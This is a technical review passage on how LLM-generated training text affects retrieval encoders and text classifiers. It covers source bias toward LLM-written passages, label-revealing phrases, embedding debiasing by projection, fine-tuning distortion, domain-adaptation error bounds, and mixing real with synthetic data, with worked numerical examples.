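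The content of the hard negatives could also be a cause. Sinha found that those from four LLMs mostly had cosine similarities near 1 with the query and with the correct passage, so some of them may have been correct answers. To improve the content, Zhang and colleagues had the LLM first list what a passage must contain to answer the query, and then write passages that each failed one requirement. Training on these alone raised the Chinese score from 0.0 to 34.6, but the better content wasn't enough to lift the scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which stayed near zero.

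They then mixed the improved passages with mined ones and added a penalty to the loss. The penalty spreads the LLM-written passages' similarities to the query over a wider range, so that similarity no longer indicates who wrote a passage. On TriviaQA, the model scored 57.6 with the improved passages and no penalty, 57.1 with the original passages and the penalty, and 59.0 with both the improved passages and the penalty. All three scores were higher than with mined non-matches alone.

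### When an LLM writes both sides

If a stylistic feature appears in 90% of the matches and 90% of the non-matches, it contributes ln(0.9/0.9) = 0 to the score. Training an encoder entirely on LLM text therefore doesn't generally teach it to treat LLM style as a sign of relevance. Fully synthetic pairs can still do harm, but a simple preference for polished prose doesn't explain it.

Training can also suffer when an LLM writes a query and its match together, because it may reuse the same phrases in both. Choi and colleagues, for example, found passages that contained the query word for word. Non-matches taken from other queries won't share those phrases, so the encoder can rely on repeated wording to identify matches. Repeated wording is less useful when people phrase their questions differently from the documents that answer them.

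The ratio also leaves the scores of human texts largely undetermined. An LLM is extremely unlikely to write a typo-filled forum post, either as a match or as a non-match, so the training data provide almost no evidence about the post's score. The encoder has to generalise from LLM text and may do so badly. Wrong pairings and a narrow range of subjects in the training data can degrade the embeddings further.

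### Phrases that give away the label

Style can also distinguish classes from one another when an LLM wrote every example. Researchers have studied this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that sees only the second sentence should do no better than always guessing the most common label. But in LLM-written datasets, a single word in that sentence is often enough to predict the label.

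*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) counts a word as a give-away if at least 80% of the second sentences containing it have the same label. In GPT-4's data, the capitalised word "There" indicated that the second sentence follows from the first. In data from the LLM Mistral, "sitting" and "couch" indicated a contradiction. Many of these words appeared in the prompt, so the LLMs may have copied them. People also leave such clues when they write examples. However, a simple classifier that used only 1 to 50 words was far more accurate on the LLM-written sets than on SNLI, a standard human-written set.

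Suppose the three labels are equally common and 80% of a word's occurrences are under one label. Seeing the word then raises the odds of that label from 1:2 to 4:1. This eightfold increase adds ln 8 ≈ 2.08 to the label's score. In human text where the word is equally common under every label, it should add nothing, but the classifier still adds 2.08. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that classifiers trained on one LLM's second sentences did much better on other LLMs' datasets than on SNLI. The LLMs therefore share some cues to the label that don't work on human text.

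Contrastive training on pairs with the same label can make an embedding encode these phrases. In the patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney, label names could separate matches from non-matches, and they were much more common in the synthetic texts than in the real ones. A general LLM style couldn't separate them, because LLMs had written all the synthetic texts.

### How ordinary search training favours LLM text

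Source bias is a retrieval model's preference for LLM-written passages over human-written ones with the same meaning. Huang and colleagues traced it to artefacts in human search data. They tested 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets in which each human passage has a counterpart that an LLM, Llama-2, rewrote. Their score looks at the top five results and weights position $i$ by $w_i=1/\log_2(1+i)$:

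$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is +1 for a human-written passage and −1 for an LLM-written one. If the top two passages are LLM-written and the next three are human-written, the score is −0.11.

Five of the models had been trained on large sets of queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. They favoured LLM text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, with averages between −0.099 and −0.115. The five general-purpose encoders gave mixed results, as did the three models trained without relevance labels. One of those three, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

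To test whether relevance training causes the bias, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the three unlabelled models on MS MARCO. Contriever's score on the MS MARCO test fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so its clear preference for human text nearly disappeared. SimCSE's score fell from +0.384 to −0.053. Eight of the 42 scores moved towards human text, although Huang and colleagues describe the shift towards LLM text as consistent. In all eight cases, the model already preferred LLM text, and training weakened that preference. After training, 38 of the 42 scores were negative, most of them modestly. Relevance training therefore seems to move models towards a mild preference for LLM text, whether they start out preferring human text or more strongly preferring LLM text.

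Length explains part of the effect, since the rewritten passages were usually shorter than the originals. When another LLM produced versions that averaged 3–45% longer than the human passages, each of the five relevance-trained models still favored LLM text on average, but the effect across all five was less than half as large (−0.047 instead of −0.105).

The likely cause is that the MS MARCO passages marked as relevant tend to be clear and well edited, while the rest of the collection is messier. Relevant passages are slightly more predictable to a language model than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, and LLM rewrites are slightly more predictable than the human originals, by 0.27. Relevant passages and LLM rewrites also use slightly rarer words.

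The embeddings show a similar overlap. For each passage, Huang and colleagues subtracted the embedding of the human version from that of the LLM version, then averaged the differences over each dataset. The average differences pointed in similar directions across datasets. In most datasets, they also partly aligned with the average difference between MS MARCO matches and non-matches. To check that this wasn't chance, they reversed randomly chosen differences, repeated this 1,000 times, and never got alignment as strong as in the real data. But individual passages vary a lot. In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the cosine between one passage's difference and the average difference was typically only 0.15, and for one passage it was −0.22.

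The best evidence for a causal effect comes from training the same BERT model on MS MARCO with different non-matches. The scores are averages over the 14 datasets.

| Non-matches in training | Source preference | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other queries' matches | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Other queries' matches and one mined passage | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One mined passage only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| A passage mined from other queries' matches | −0.023 | 0.478 |

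When the matches and non-matches both came from passages that people had marked as relevant, the encoder had little preference for LLM text. When the non-matches came from the wider collection, the preference was over four times as strong. The non-matches in the last row also came from a keyword search, which rules out the explanation that hard negatives create the bias just by being hard. Avoiding the bias made retrieval slightly worse.

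A retriever trained only on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, favoured LLM text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263, so the effect isn't specific to MS MARCO either.

These encoders learned from the MS MARCO and Natural Questions retrieval data, not from LLM-written text. The experiments show that an encoder can learn to treat style as a sign of relevance, but not that synthetic training text causes it to do so.

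### Changing who wrote the training passages

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, varied the source of the training passages directly. They fine-tuned four encoders either on human passages or on Llama-2 rewrites of the same passages, with the same queries and settings. The test collection contained both versions. The table shows the nDCG@1 for finding the correct human version minus the nDCG@1 for finding the LLM version, as a percentage of their average. Positive numbers mean a preference for human text. (The formula they print would give half these values, but their underlying scores match this definition.)

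| Encoder | Natural Questions: before | After human text | After LLM text | SciFact: before | After human text | After LLM text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | +51.0 | +43.7 | −5.7 | −117.2 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| Contriever | +17.7 | +96.4 | −49.7 | +19.9 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −95.6 | +46.4 | +16.1 | −11.3 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever (All) | −91.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 | +8.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |

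In all eight comparisons, training on LLM text produced a stronger preference for LLM text, or a weaker one for human text, than training on the human originals. This is good evidence that whether a human or an LLM wrote the training passages affects the encoder's preference. But training on LLM text didn't always increase an encoder's initial preference for LLM text. Both AugTriever models began with a very strong preference for LLM text on Natural Questions, and training on LLM text removed most or all of it.

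A retriever's preference can also change without its search getting worse. After training on human text, Contriever ranked the correct human passage first for 41.7% of the Natural Questions queries and the LLM version first for 14.6%. After training on LLM text, it did so for 22.1% and 36.7%. Each query has about one correct passage in each version, so Contriever ranked a correct passage first in the mixed collection for about 56% of queries after training on human text and 59% after training on LLM text. Xion and Nejdl don't report a test on human passages alone, which would have measured degradation more directly.

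The density ratio doesn't fully explain these results. Xion and Nejdl describe no mined non-matches, so the non-matches were presumably other passages from the same batch, written by the same kind of writer as the matches. If so, style couldn't have distinguished matches from non-matches. More likely, the encoder learned how questions relate to passages in one style, and what it learned carried over imperfectly to the other. Contriever's strong preference for human text after training on human text also fits this explanation.

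Some of the preference may come from training on particular passages, because the training and test queries draw on the same collection. For Natural Questions, the 30,000 training pairs cover at most about 27% of the passages. A test on a separate collection would show how much of the preference comes from style in general.

### Do retrievers simply prefer predictable text?

A rival explanation is that retrieval models favour LLM text because it is usually more predictable, with a lower perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures gave less predictable text, and the retriever ANCE gave that text lower relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in each of three datasets. Human annotators found only small differences in quality between the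 versions, so a loss of meaning doesn't easily explain the result.

They also tried to estimate the causal effect of perplexity in six retrievers on three datasets. Lower perplexity significantly raised the relevance score in 10 of the 18 combinations, and the effect wasn't statistically significant in the other eight. However, their method predicted perplexity only from whether a text was the LLM or human version. With a single yes-or-no predictor, the estimate is the average difference in relevance score between the versions divided by their average difference in perplexity. It would be negative whenever a retriever scored the LLM versions higher, even if the reason was their vocabulary or length.

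Wang and colleagues argue that the bias arises because learning to predict words and learning to retrieve documents change a model in similar ways. If so, most encoders built on pretrained language models should show the bias. But encoders trained without relevance labels have mixed preferences, and SimCSE favours human text, which counts against this argument. Huang and colleagues also found that perplexity correlated at only −0.02 to −0.03 with the scores of relevance-trained models across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. Predictability is probably one of several artefacts that models can learn from relevance training.

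Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder by reattaching a word-prediction layer to it. The more predictable version of a passage got the higher relevance score only about half the time, and 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the layer was made for the encoder as it was before retrieval training, so its perplexities may no longer be reliable.

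### Removing a style direction

If style occupies a consistent direction in the embedding space, a developer can remove it without retraining. Let $n$ be the average difference between LLM and human embeddings, scaled to length 1. Huang and colleagues replaced each passage embedding $v$ with

$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

Suppose $n$ is (0.6, 0.8), a human-written passage has the embedding (1, 2), and its LLM rewrite has the embedding (1.6, 2.8). Their dot products with $n$ are 2.2 and 3.2. Subtracting 2.2$n$ from the first and 3.2$n$ from the second gives (−0.32, 0.24) for both, so the retriever can no longer rank one above the other. But two passages with different meanings would also end up with the same embedding if their original embeddings differed only along $n$.

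For each test dataset, Huang and colleagues estimated $n$ from 1,100 pairs of passages in the other datasets. The projection reduced the average preference for LLM text in all five relevance-trained models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.014 |
| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.055 |
| DRAGON | −0.099 | −0.067 |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.039 |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.071 |

The result for ANCE looks better than it is, because its bias reversed to favor human text on some datasets, which cancels part of the remaining bias toward LLM text on others. Its average absolute bias fell from 0.106 to 0.041. In a smaller test on five datasets, the projection left 51% of the original bias, while a correction based on perplexity left 65%. On passages from a newer LLM, Qwen3-32B, the projection reduced the bias in 23 of 25 combinations. Huang and colleagues give no retrieval accuracy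 for the projected embeddings, so how much meaning the projection removes is unknown.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, did measure usefulness, although the sources they removed were kinds of document, such as newspaper articles and congressional bills, and languages. Their method, LEACE, looks for the matrix $P$ that changes the embeddings $X$ as little as possible while removing all correlation with the source $C$:

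$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{Cov}(PX,C)=0$$

Afterwards, no linear classifier can identify a document's source better than chance. With all ten encoders, clusters of bills, executive orders and newspaper articles matched the documents' topics better, and performance on unrelated benchmarks didn't fall. In a multilingual search test, the share of queries for which the right document ranked first rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

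Synthetic text may be a harder case, because it can differ from real text in subject as well as style. If an LLM writes too many texts about hearing aids, removing everything that identifies the LLM may also remove some information about hearing aids. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort a text's meaning when that meaning is related to the source.

Removal can also be incomplete. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) found that a nonlinear classifier could sometimes still recover the source when a linear one did little better than chance. Removing more source information also didn't always make the embeddings more useful. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three publishers, they compared LEACE with a version that used source labels guessed by clustering. The guessed labels left more information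 about the publisher, which a linear classifier recovered with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the true labels and 0.5 for chance. Yet the embeddings were almost as good at retrieving summaries of the same case, with 79% of them appearing in the top ten, compared with 80% for the true labels.

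## What does narrow training text do to the rest of the embedding space?

Fine-tuning an encoder on a narrow set of texts can also change its embeddings of very different texts. The encoder uses the same weights for every text, so an update that separates the embeddings of two synthetic patents can also shift those of two forum posts. This can happen even if the encoder has learned no style shortcut, and narrow human-written training text can cause it too.

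### A two-layer model

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. A matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, which play the part of the embedding, and an output layer $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^\top Bx$. Pretraining has already produced a good $B$, but $v$ starts at zero or at random values. Fine-tuning adjusts both to reduce the squared error on the training examples. The gradient for $B$ has one term per example:

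$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_i (v^\top Bx_i-y_i)\,v\,x_i^\top$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input $x_i$, so that $x_i^\top u=0$, then no update changes $Bu$. Training therefore changes the features along directions present in the training data and leaves them unchanged along the others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It does harm because the output layer adapts to the changed features and then applies the same weights to the unchanged ones.

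Suppose that the correct answer is $20x_1+20x_2$ and the pretrained feature is $3x_1+3x_2$. Multiplying the feature by 20/3 would give the right answer for every input, but all the training examples have $x_2=0$. Let $b_1$ be the feature's weight on $x_1$, and let the output weight $v$ start at 0. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so with very small steps $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 9. Training stops when $vb_1=20$, which gives $v=4$ and $b_1=5$. The weight on $x_2$ is still 3. The model now correctly outputs 20 for the input (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it outputs 4 × 3 = 12 instead of 20.

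Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because the answer for (0, 1) rises steadily from 0 to 12. Training only the output weight would help, because the weight would reach 20/3 and the model would give the right answer for every input. Fine-tuning the whole network from that point would change nothing, since the error would already be zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest training the output layer first and the whole network afterwards.

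Encoders trained contrastively often have no separate output layer, but part of the argument still applies. If the embedding of a text is $Bx$, any loss computed from the training embeddings has a gradient of the form $\sum_i g_i x_i^\top$, which again doesn't change how $B$ maps directions perpendicular to every training input $x_i$. The distortion then affects comparisons between texts. Suppose an encoder initially leaves its two-dimensional inputs unchanged, and training on synthetic text triples the first coordinate. A human query is at (1, 2), passage A at (0, 2) and passage B at (2, 0). Before training, the query's cosine similarity is 0.89 with A and 0.45 with B. After training, the query is at (3, 2), B is at (6, 0) and A hasn't moved. The query's similarity is now 0.55 with A and 0.83 with B, so B ranks first.

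### What happens in real networks

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on the image networks of the time. On images similar to the training images, fine-tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 82.9% for training only the output layer. On ten sets of less familiar images, fine-tuning the whole network did worse, averaging 59.3% compared with 66.2%. Training the output layer first and then the whole network gave the best average on both kinds of images (85.7% and 68.9%).

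Full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were poorer, even on unfamiliar images, and when the test images closely resembled the training images. The harm therefore seems to occur only when the starting model is good and the test data differ greatly from the training data. This fits the earlier contrast between the finished patent encoder and the bare Mistral-7B network.

One measurement fits the linear model less well, because the features of unfamiliar inputs also moved in a deep network. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, or 89% as far.

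Later work on language models also shows that training can harm a model's handling of tokens that are absent from the training data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) continued training small models on new text, such as Korean or code, and froze groups of weights to find which ones caused forgetting. It traced the forgetting to the output vectors of tokens that never appear in the new text. A language model uses these vectors to score each possible next token. Training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers all the others, so it only ever lowers the scores of absent tokens. Retrieval encoders don't use these scores, so this mechanism may not apply to contrastive training.

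Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*. They trained the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to find "skills", short instruction files that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Of their 13,271 training examples, 157 were real, 4,256 were paraphrases of real tasks and 8,858 were fully synthetic. They tested the encoder on six BEIR datasets unrelated to skills. The table shows recall@10, the percentage of correct documents that appear in the top ten.

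| Test set | Before training | After strong tuning | After gentle tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 93.1 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| FiQA | 47.6 | 36.5 | 47.0 |
| NFCorpus | 16.2 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| SciDocs | 20.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| SciFact | 81.8 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Quora | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 |

Strong tuning lowered all six scores. Gentle tuning used a quarter of the learning rate, adjusted fewer weights and added a penalty for moving the embeddings of the training skills. The penalty probably mattered little, because the gentle settings worked about as well without it on the skill tests. Even on new synthetic tasks, gentle tuning gave better recall (60.8%, against 57.7% after strong tuning and 53.4% before training).

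The training text was narrow as well as mostly synthetic. Only 140 skills, 0.52% of those available for training, appeared as correct answers. Murtaza and colleagues didn't apply the strong settings to an equally large and narrow set of human-written tasks, so their results don't show that LLM writing caused the drop. They suggest that the embeddings had drifted, but they measured only retrieval and didn't test this.

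### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier can do when its training and test data differ. With $Q$ for synthetic text and $P$ for real text, as before, and $H$ for the set of classifiers that training could produce, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_P(h)\le\varepsilon_Q(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(Q,P)+\lambda$$

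The left side is the classifier's error rate on real text, and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ is its error rate on synthetic text, measured against the synthetic labels.

The term $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures the gap between the two kinds of text. It takes any two classifiers in $H$, compares how often they disagree on synthetic and on real text, and doubles the largest difference that any pair can produce:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(Q,P)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_Q[h\neq h']-\Pr_P[h\neq h']\big|$$

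If two classifiers agree on every synthetic review but disagree on 30% of real ones, half the divergence is at least 0.30. Testing on synthetic reviews can't show which classifier is better on real text.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve on the two kinds of text, $\min_{h}[\varepsilon_Q(h)+\varepsilon_P(h)]$. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $H$ has low error on both. In practice, researchers have to estimate the divergence from samples, which adds another term, one that shrinks as they collect more unlabelled text.

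If the synthetic error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, the real error can't exceed 0.39, but it could still be 0.03. A large divergence raises the limit but not necessarily the error, because the divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in $H$, and training may produce neither of them. For example, a sentiment classifier that ignores punctuation will do equally well on tidy and untidy reviews, however much their punctuation differs.

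The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose $H$ includes a classifier that flags 90% of LLM texts and 10% of human ones, which is realistic because simple classifiers can easily tell the two apart. It disagrees with a classifier that never flags anything on 90% of LLM texts and 10% of human ones. Half the divergence is then at least 0.8, so the formula allows an error of 80%. Yet in the experiments on objective and subjective labels, a classifier trained only on LLM-written news scored 88.6 on real news topics.

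Wrong labels enter through $\lambda$. Imagine that the synthetic texts are exactly like the real ones, but a fifth of them systematically carry the wrong label. The divergence is zero. A classifier that learns the synthetic labels perfectly has a synthetic error of zero and a real error of 0.2. No classifier can fit both sets of labels, so $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the limit is exact. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled real text. (Ben-David and colleagues also give a simpler version of the formula, with a separate term for how often the two sets of labels disagree.)

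In a second experiment by Murtaza and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote 1,669 tasks, each for one chosen skill. Recall on 75 real tasks fell from 60.4% to 57.8% after training on the synthetic tasks alone, but was 60.7% after training on the few available real tasks. However, the researchers selected the skills that counted as correct for each synthetic task by a random draw, weighted by how a search system had ranked them. About three-quarters of the matches (4,122 of 5,463) were skills that had ranked close to the chosen one. Some of these may help with the task, but nobody checked, so poor labels could account for the whole drop.

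The formula applies to binary classifiers. It doesn't cover rankings or distances between embeddings, so for a retrieval encoder it helps separate possible causes of harm but doesn't bound how large the harm can be.

### Measuring the spread of embeddings

Researchers often suspect that narrow training makes embeddings bunch together. Effective rank measures roughly how many directions of the space carry appreciable variation. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main directions (unrelated to the $\lambda$ above), and let $p_i$ be each one's share of the total. Then

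$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions each have a variance of 1, each one's share of the total variance is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. With variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 2.56. Dividing the effective rank by the number of dimensions gives a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.64 in the second example.

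Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions, often measured by the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts. Adding the same vector to every embedding can raise this average without changing the covariance matrix or the effective rank. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.96. Such a shift needn't harm search. If a system ranks documents by dot product, adding the same vector to every document changes all the scores for a query by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

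*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked both measures as language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters went through several stages of fine-tuning. After each stage, the researchers computed the measures on the same 12,000 texts and gave the model a short, fixed amount of training on a new task. The table shows one sequence for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with effective rank on the 0-to-1 scale.

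| After training on | Score on the trained task | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 54.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |

As the embeddings became more concentrated, the model got worse at learning new tasks. But everything in the table changes with the amount of training, so it can't show that the concentration caused the difficulty. A short return to general instructions raised the effective rank to 0.64 and the new-task score to 65.2. This is better evidence that concentration was the cause, though the additional general training could have raised the score by itself. Liu and colleagues describe their training data only by category and don't say how much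 of it LLMs wrote, so their results concern successive narrow training rather than LLM-generated text specifically.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that effective rank doesn't reliably predict how well a model fine-tunes. They pretrained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, on the Pile, a large general text collection, and then fine-tuned them on Python code. The best models tended to have a high effective rank, but many others with an equal or higher rank did much worse. How much of the Pile the models forgot was also largely independent of rank, and some of the lowest-rank models did best on the Pile after fine-tuning. Rank mostly reflected training settings. For instance, larger batches raised it without reliably improving the model.

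The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues used the vectors that a model computes for its input. Kulkarni and colleagues mainly used the weight matrix that converts the final vector into token scores, and computed the shares from its singular values. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the cloud with variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would have an effective rank of 3.58 by that method instead of 2.56. But Kulkarni and colleagues also examined the final layer's vectors, and their effective rank didn't reliably predict performance either. A fall in effective rank after training on synthetic text would therefore be a reason to test the encoder on human text, but it couldn't replace that test.

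### An encoder trained on definitions

In *Enhancing Domain-Specific Encoder Models with LLM-Generated Data*, Brinner, Al Mustafa and Zarrieß (2025) observed that an encoder trained on narrow synthetic text first improved and then declined. They studied the field of invasion biology, which concerns species that spread outside their native range. They took 5,197 concepts from two ontologies, which are structured catalogues of a field's concepts, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five one-sentence definitions of each. The ontologies supplied at least one more definition per concept.

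They trained the encoder DeBERTa on these definitions in two ways. One was to predict hidden words. The other was contrastive, with two definitions of the same concept as a match and definitions of other concepts as non-matches. If $a$ and $p$ are the embeddings of the matching definitions and $n$ that of a non-match, the loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\ \lVert a-p\rVert-\lVert a-n\rVert+1\big)$$

During training, Brinner and colleagues tracked how well the encoder identified which of ten hypotheses in invasion biology a scientific abstract addresses. With both methods, performance peaked after about 40,000 batches and then fell. When the encoder instead predicted hidden words in sentences from abstracts, performance peaked at about 200,000 batches and held steady even after twice as much training. The decline was much smaller with the contrastive method. They think this is because the loss reaches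 zero once a non-match is at least 1 further away than the match. For example, if the match is 0.4 away and the non-match is 1.5 away, the loss is zero and the three definitions no longer change the encoder.

Training on the definitions improved the encoder before its performance declined. Its average score on four invasion-biology tasks rose from 0.483 to 0.496 when it was trained to predict hidden words in the definitions, and to 0.507 with contrastive training, the same score as with the abstracts. Brinner and colleagues don't report how far performance later fell, so it may never have dropped below its starting level.

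The paper suggests model collapse as a possible explanation, but its training text came from only one round of generation. It also notes that definitions vary less than sentences from abstracts, so the encoder may have been forgetting other kinds of language. Human-written definitions might have had the same effect, but the study didn't include an encoder trained only on those.

### Synthetic origin or narrowness?

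Fine-tuning on narrow human-written text can make an encoder worse at retrieving other text. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a search system for the technical support team of a Romanian government agency. Fine-tuning the encoder bge-m3 on 4,835 pairs from real support tickets raised recall@10 on new tickets from 66.3% to 85.0%. But on the agency's procedures and manuals, the average reciprocal rank of the right passage fell from 0.613 to 0.562. Recall also fell, from 88.1% to 84.9%, but that is a difference of only four of the 126 test queries.

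Mușetoiu then had an LLM write questions about the procedures and manuals and retrained the encoder on both these and the tickets. Scores on the documents returned to or exceeded their original level, and recall on tickets stayed at 85.0%. The gain on documents may be overstated, because the same LLM wrote the test questions. Even so, the synthetic text appears to have repaired damage done by human text, by supplying examples of a kind of document neglected in the earlier training.

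In the patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney, the real and synthetic pairs drew on the same patents and labels, but only the synthetic pairs made the encoder worse. A narrow range of subjects therefore can't explain the difference, though genre or length might. The test documents were all patents, so the experiment didn't measure effects on the rest of the embedding space.

None of the experiments on synthetic-only training described so far compared embeddings of the same human texts before and after that training. Researchers could embed a varied collection of human texts with both versions of the encoder, then compare the average cosine between texts, the effective rank and each text's ten nearest neighbours. The distance each vector moves would be misleading by itself, because rotating the whole space moves the vectors without changing the cosines between them. Retrieval tests on the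 same texts would show whether the changes affect search results.

The invasion-biology experiment lacks a control using human text as narrow as the LLM's definitions. People could write as many definitions of each concept as the LLM did, at similar length, and the encoder could train on them for the same number of batches. Adding LLM-written abstracts would give four conditions: definitions and abstracts, each written by people and by an LLM. If both sets of definitions did similar damage and neither set of abstracts did much, narrowness would be the likely cause. If the LLM's texts did more damage than people's in both genres, their origin would matter too.

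Matching human and LLM definitions by subject and length might not be enough, because an LLM's five definitions of a concept may resemble each other more than five people's would. Researchers could select human definitions that are equally similar to each other, judged by their embeddings before training. They would also need to check that both sets are correct and repeat the comparison with gentle and strong tuning, since strong tuning could damage the encoder in every condition and hide the difference.

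## How much does mixing in real text repair?

Adding real text to a synthetic training set usually repairs most of the damage from training on synthetic text alone. In the patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney, adding real text raised a classifier's score from 0.290 to about 0.70 and made a fine-tuned encoder perform as well as one trained only on real pairs. When real text was very scarce, though, the mixture left the encoder slightly worse than before fine-tuning. The synthetic text's contribution to a mixture is harder to determine, because a larger training set also means more training.

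### Why a mixture can beat both of its parts

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate an average and has 25 real measurements with a variance of 1. Their mean has an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. The researcher also has unlimited synthetic values, but their average is off by 0.2, so using them alone gives a squared error of 0.2², which is also 0.04. If the estimate gives a weight of $w$ to the synthetic average and $1-w$ to the real one, its expected squared error is

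$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+w^2b^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real values, $n$ is their number and $b$ is the synthetic bias. Equal weights give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, half the error of either source. The best weight for the synthetic average is

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n+b^2}$$

With 400 real measurements, the real mean alone has an error of only 0.0025. The best synthetic weight falls to about 0.06, which lowers the error only to 0.0024. Equal weights would raise the error to 0.0106, about four times that of the real mean alone.

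Simply pooling the data can also go wrong. If the researcher averages 25 real values with 100,000 synthetic ones, the real values barely affect the average and the error returns to 0.04. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) proves that weighting every value equally is not, in general, the best way to estimate a mean from mixed data.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, extend this reasoning to models that learn a function. They also treat synthetic data as an unlimited but biased source, and predict that the error on real data first falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows. For kernel regression, a method of fitting smooth functions, they derive the best number of synthetic examples by minimising an upper bound on the error. This number grows roughly as the three-quarters power of the number of real examples, so a developer with 16 times as much real data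 would want only about eight times as much synthetic data. They found the predicted curve in tests on photographs and brain scans, but didn't test text.

Experiments on text show a similar decline in the value of synthetic data. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 training examples for each of six tasks. Adding 100 real examples improved RoBERTa's F1 score on every task, by 9 points on average. The gain was smallest on film reviews (84.5 to 87.4) and largest on emotion in tweets (40.4 to 56.8). Another 100 synthetic examples would probably have helped much less, because returns were already diminishing at 1,000. Adding synthetic examples to 100 real ones raised scores on all six tasks, by 3% to 26%, but adding them to 1,000 real ones raised scores on only four, each by less than 5%.

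### How much of the gain is just more training?

The clearest test is an experiment by Yousefiramandi and Cooney with their smallest set of real patents, which had 165. They fixed the size of the training set and varied the share of real text from 0% to 100%. To fill the all-real set, they drew repeatedly from the 165 patents until it was as large as the others. This duplicate-to-match control gives the classifier as much training as a mixture does but no new text.

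The table shows micro F1 for two classifiers. The last row comes from the paper's main experiment, which added a full synthetic set to the 165 patents without repeating the patents.

| Training data | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| The same patents, repeated to match | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| Best fixed-size mixture (20–30% real) | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| Synthetic only | 0.290 | 0.183 |
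| 165 real patents and the best synthetic set | 0.702 | 0.622 |

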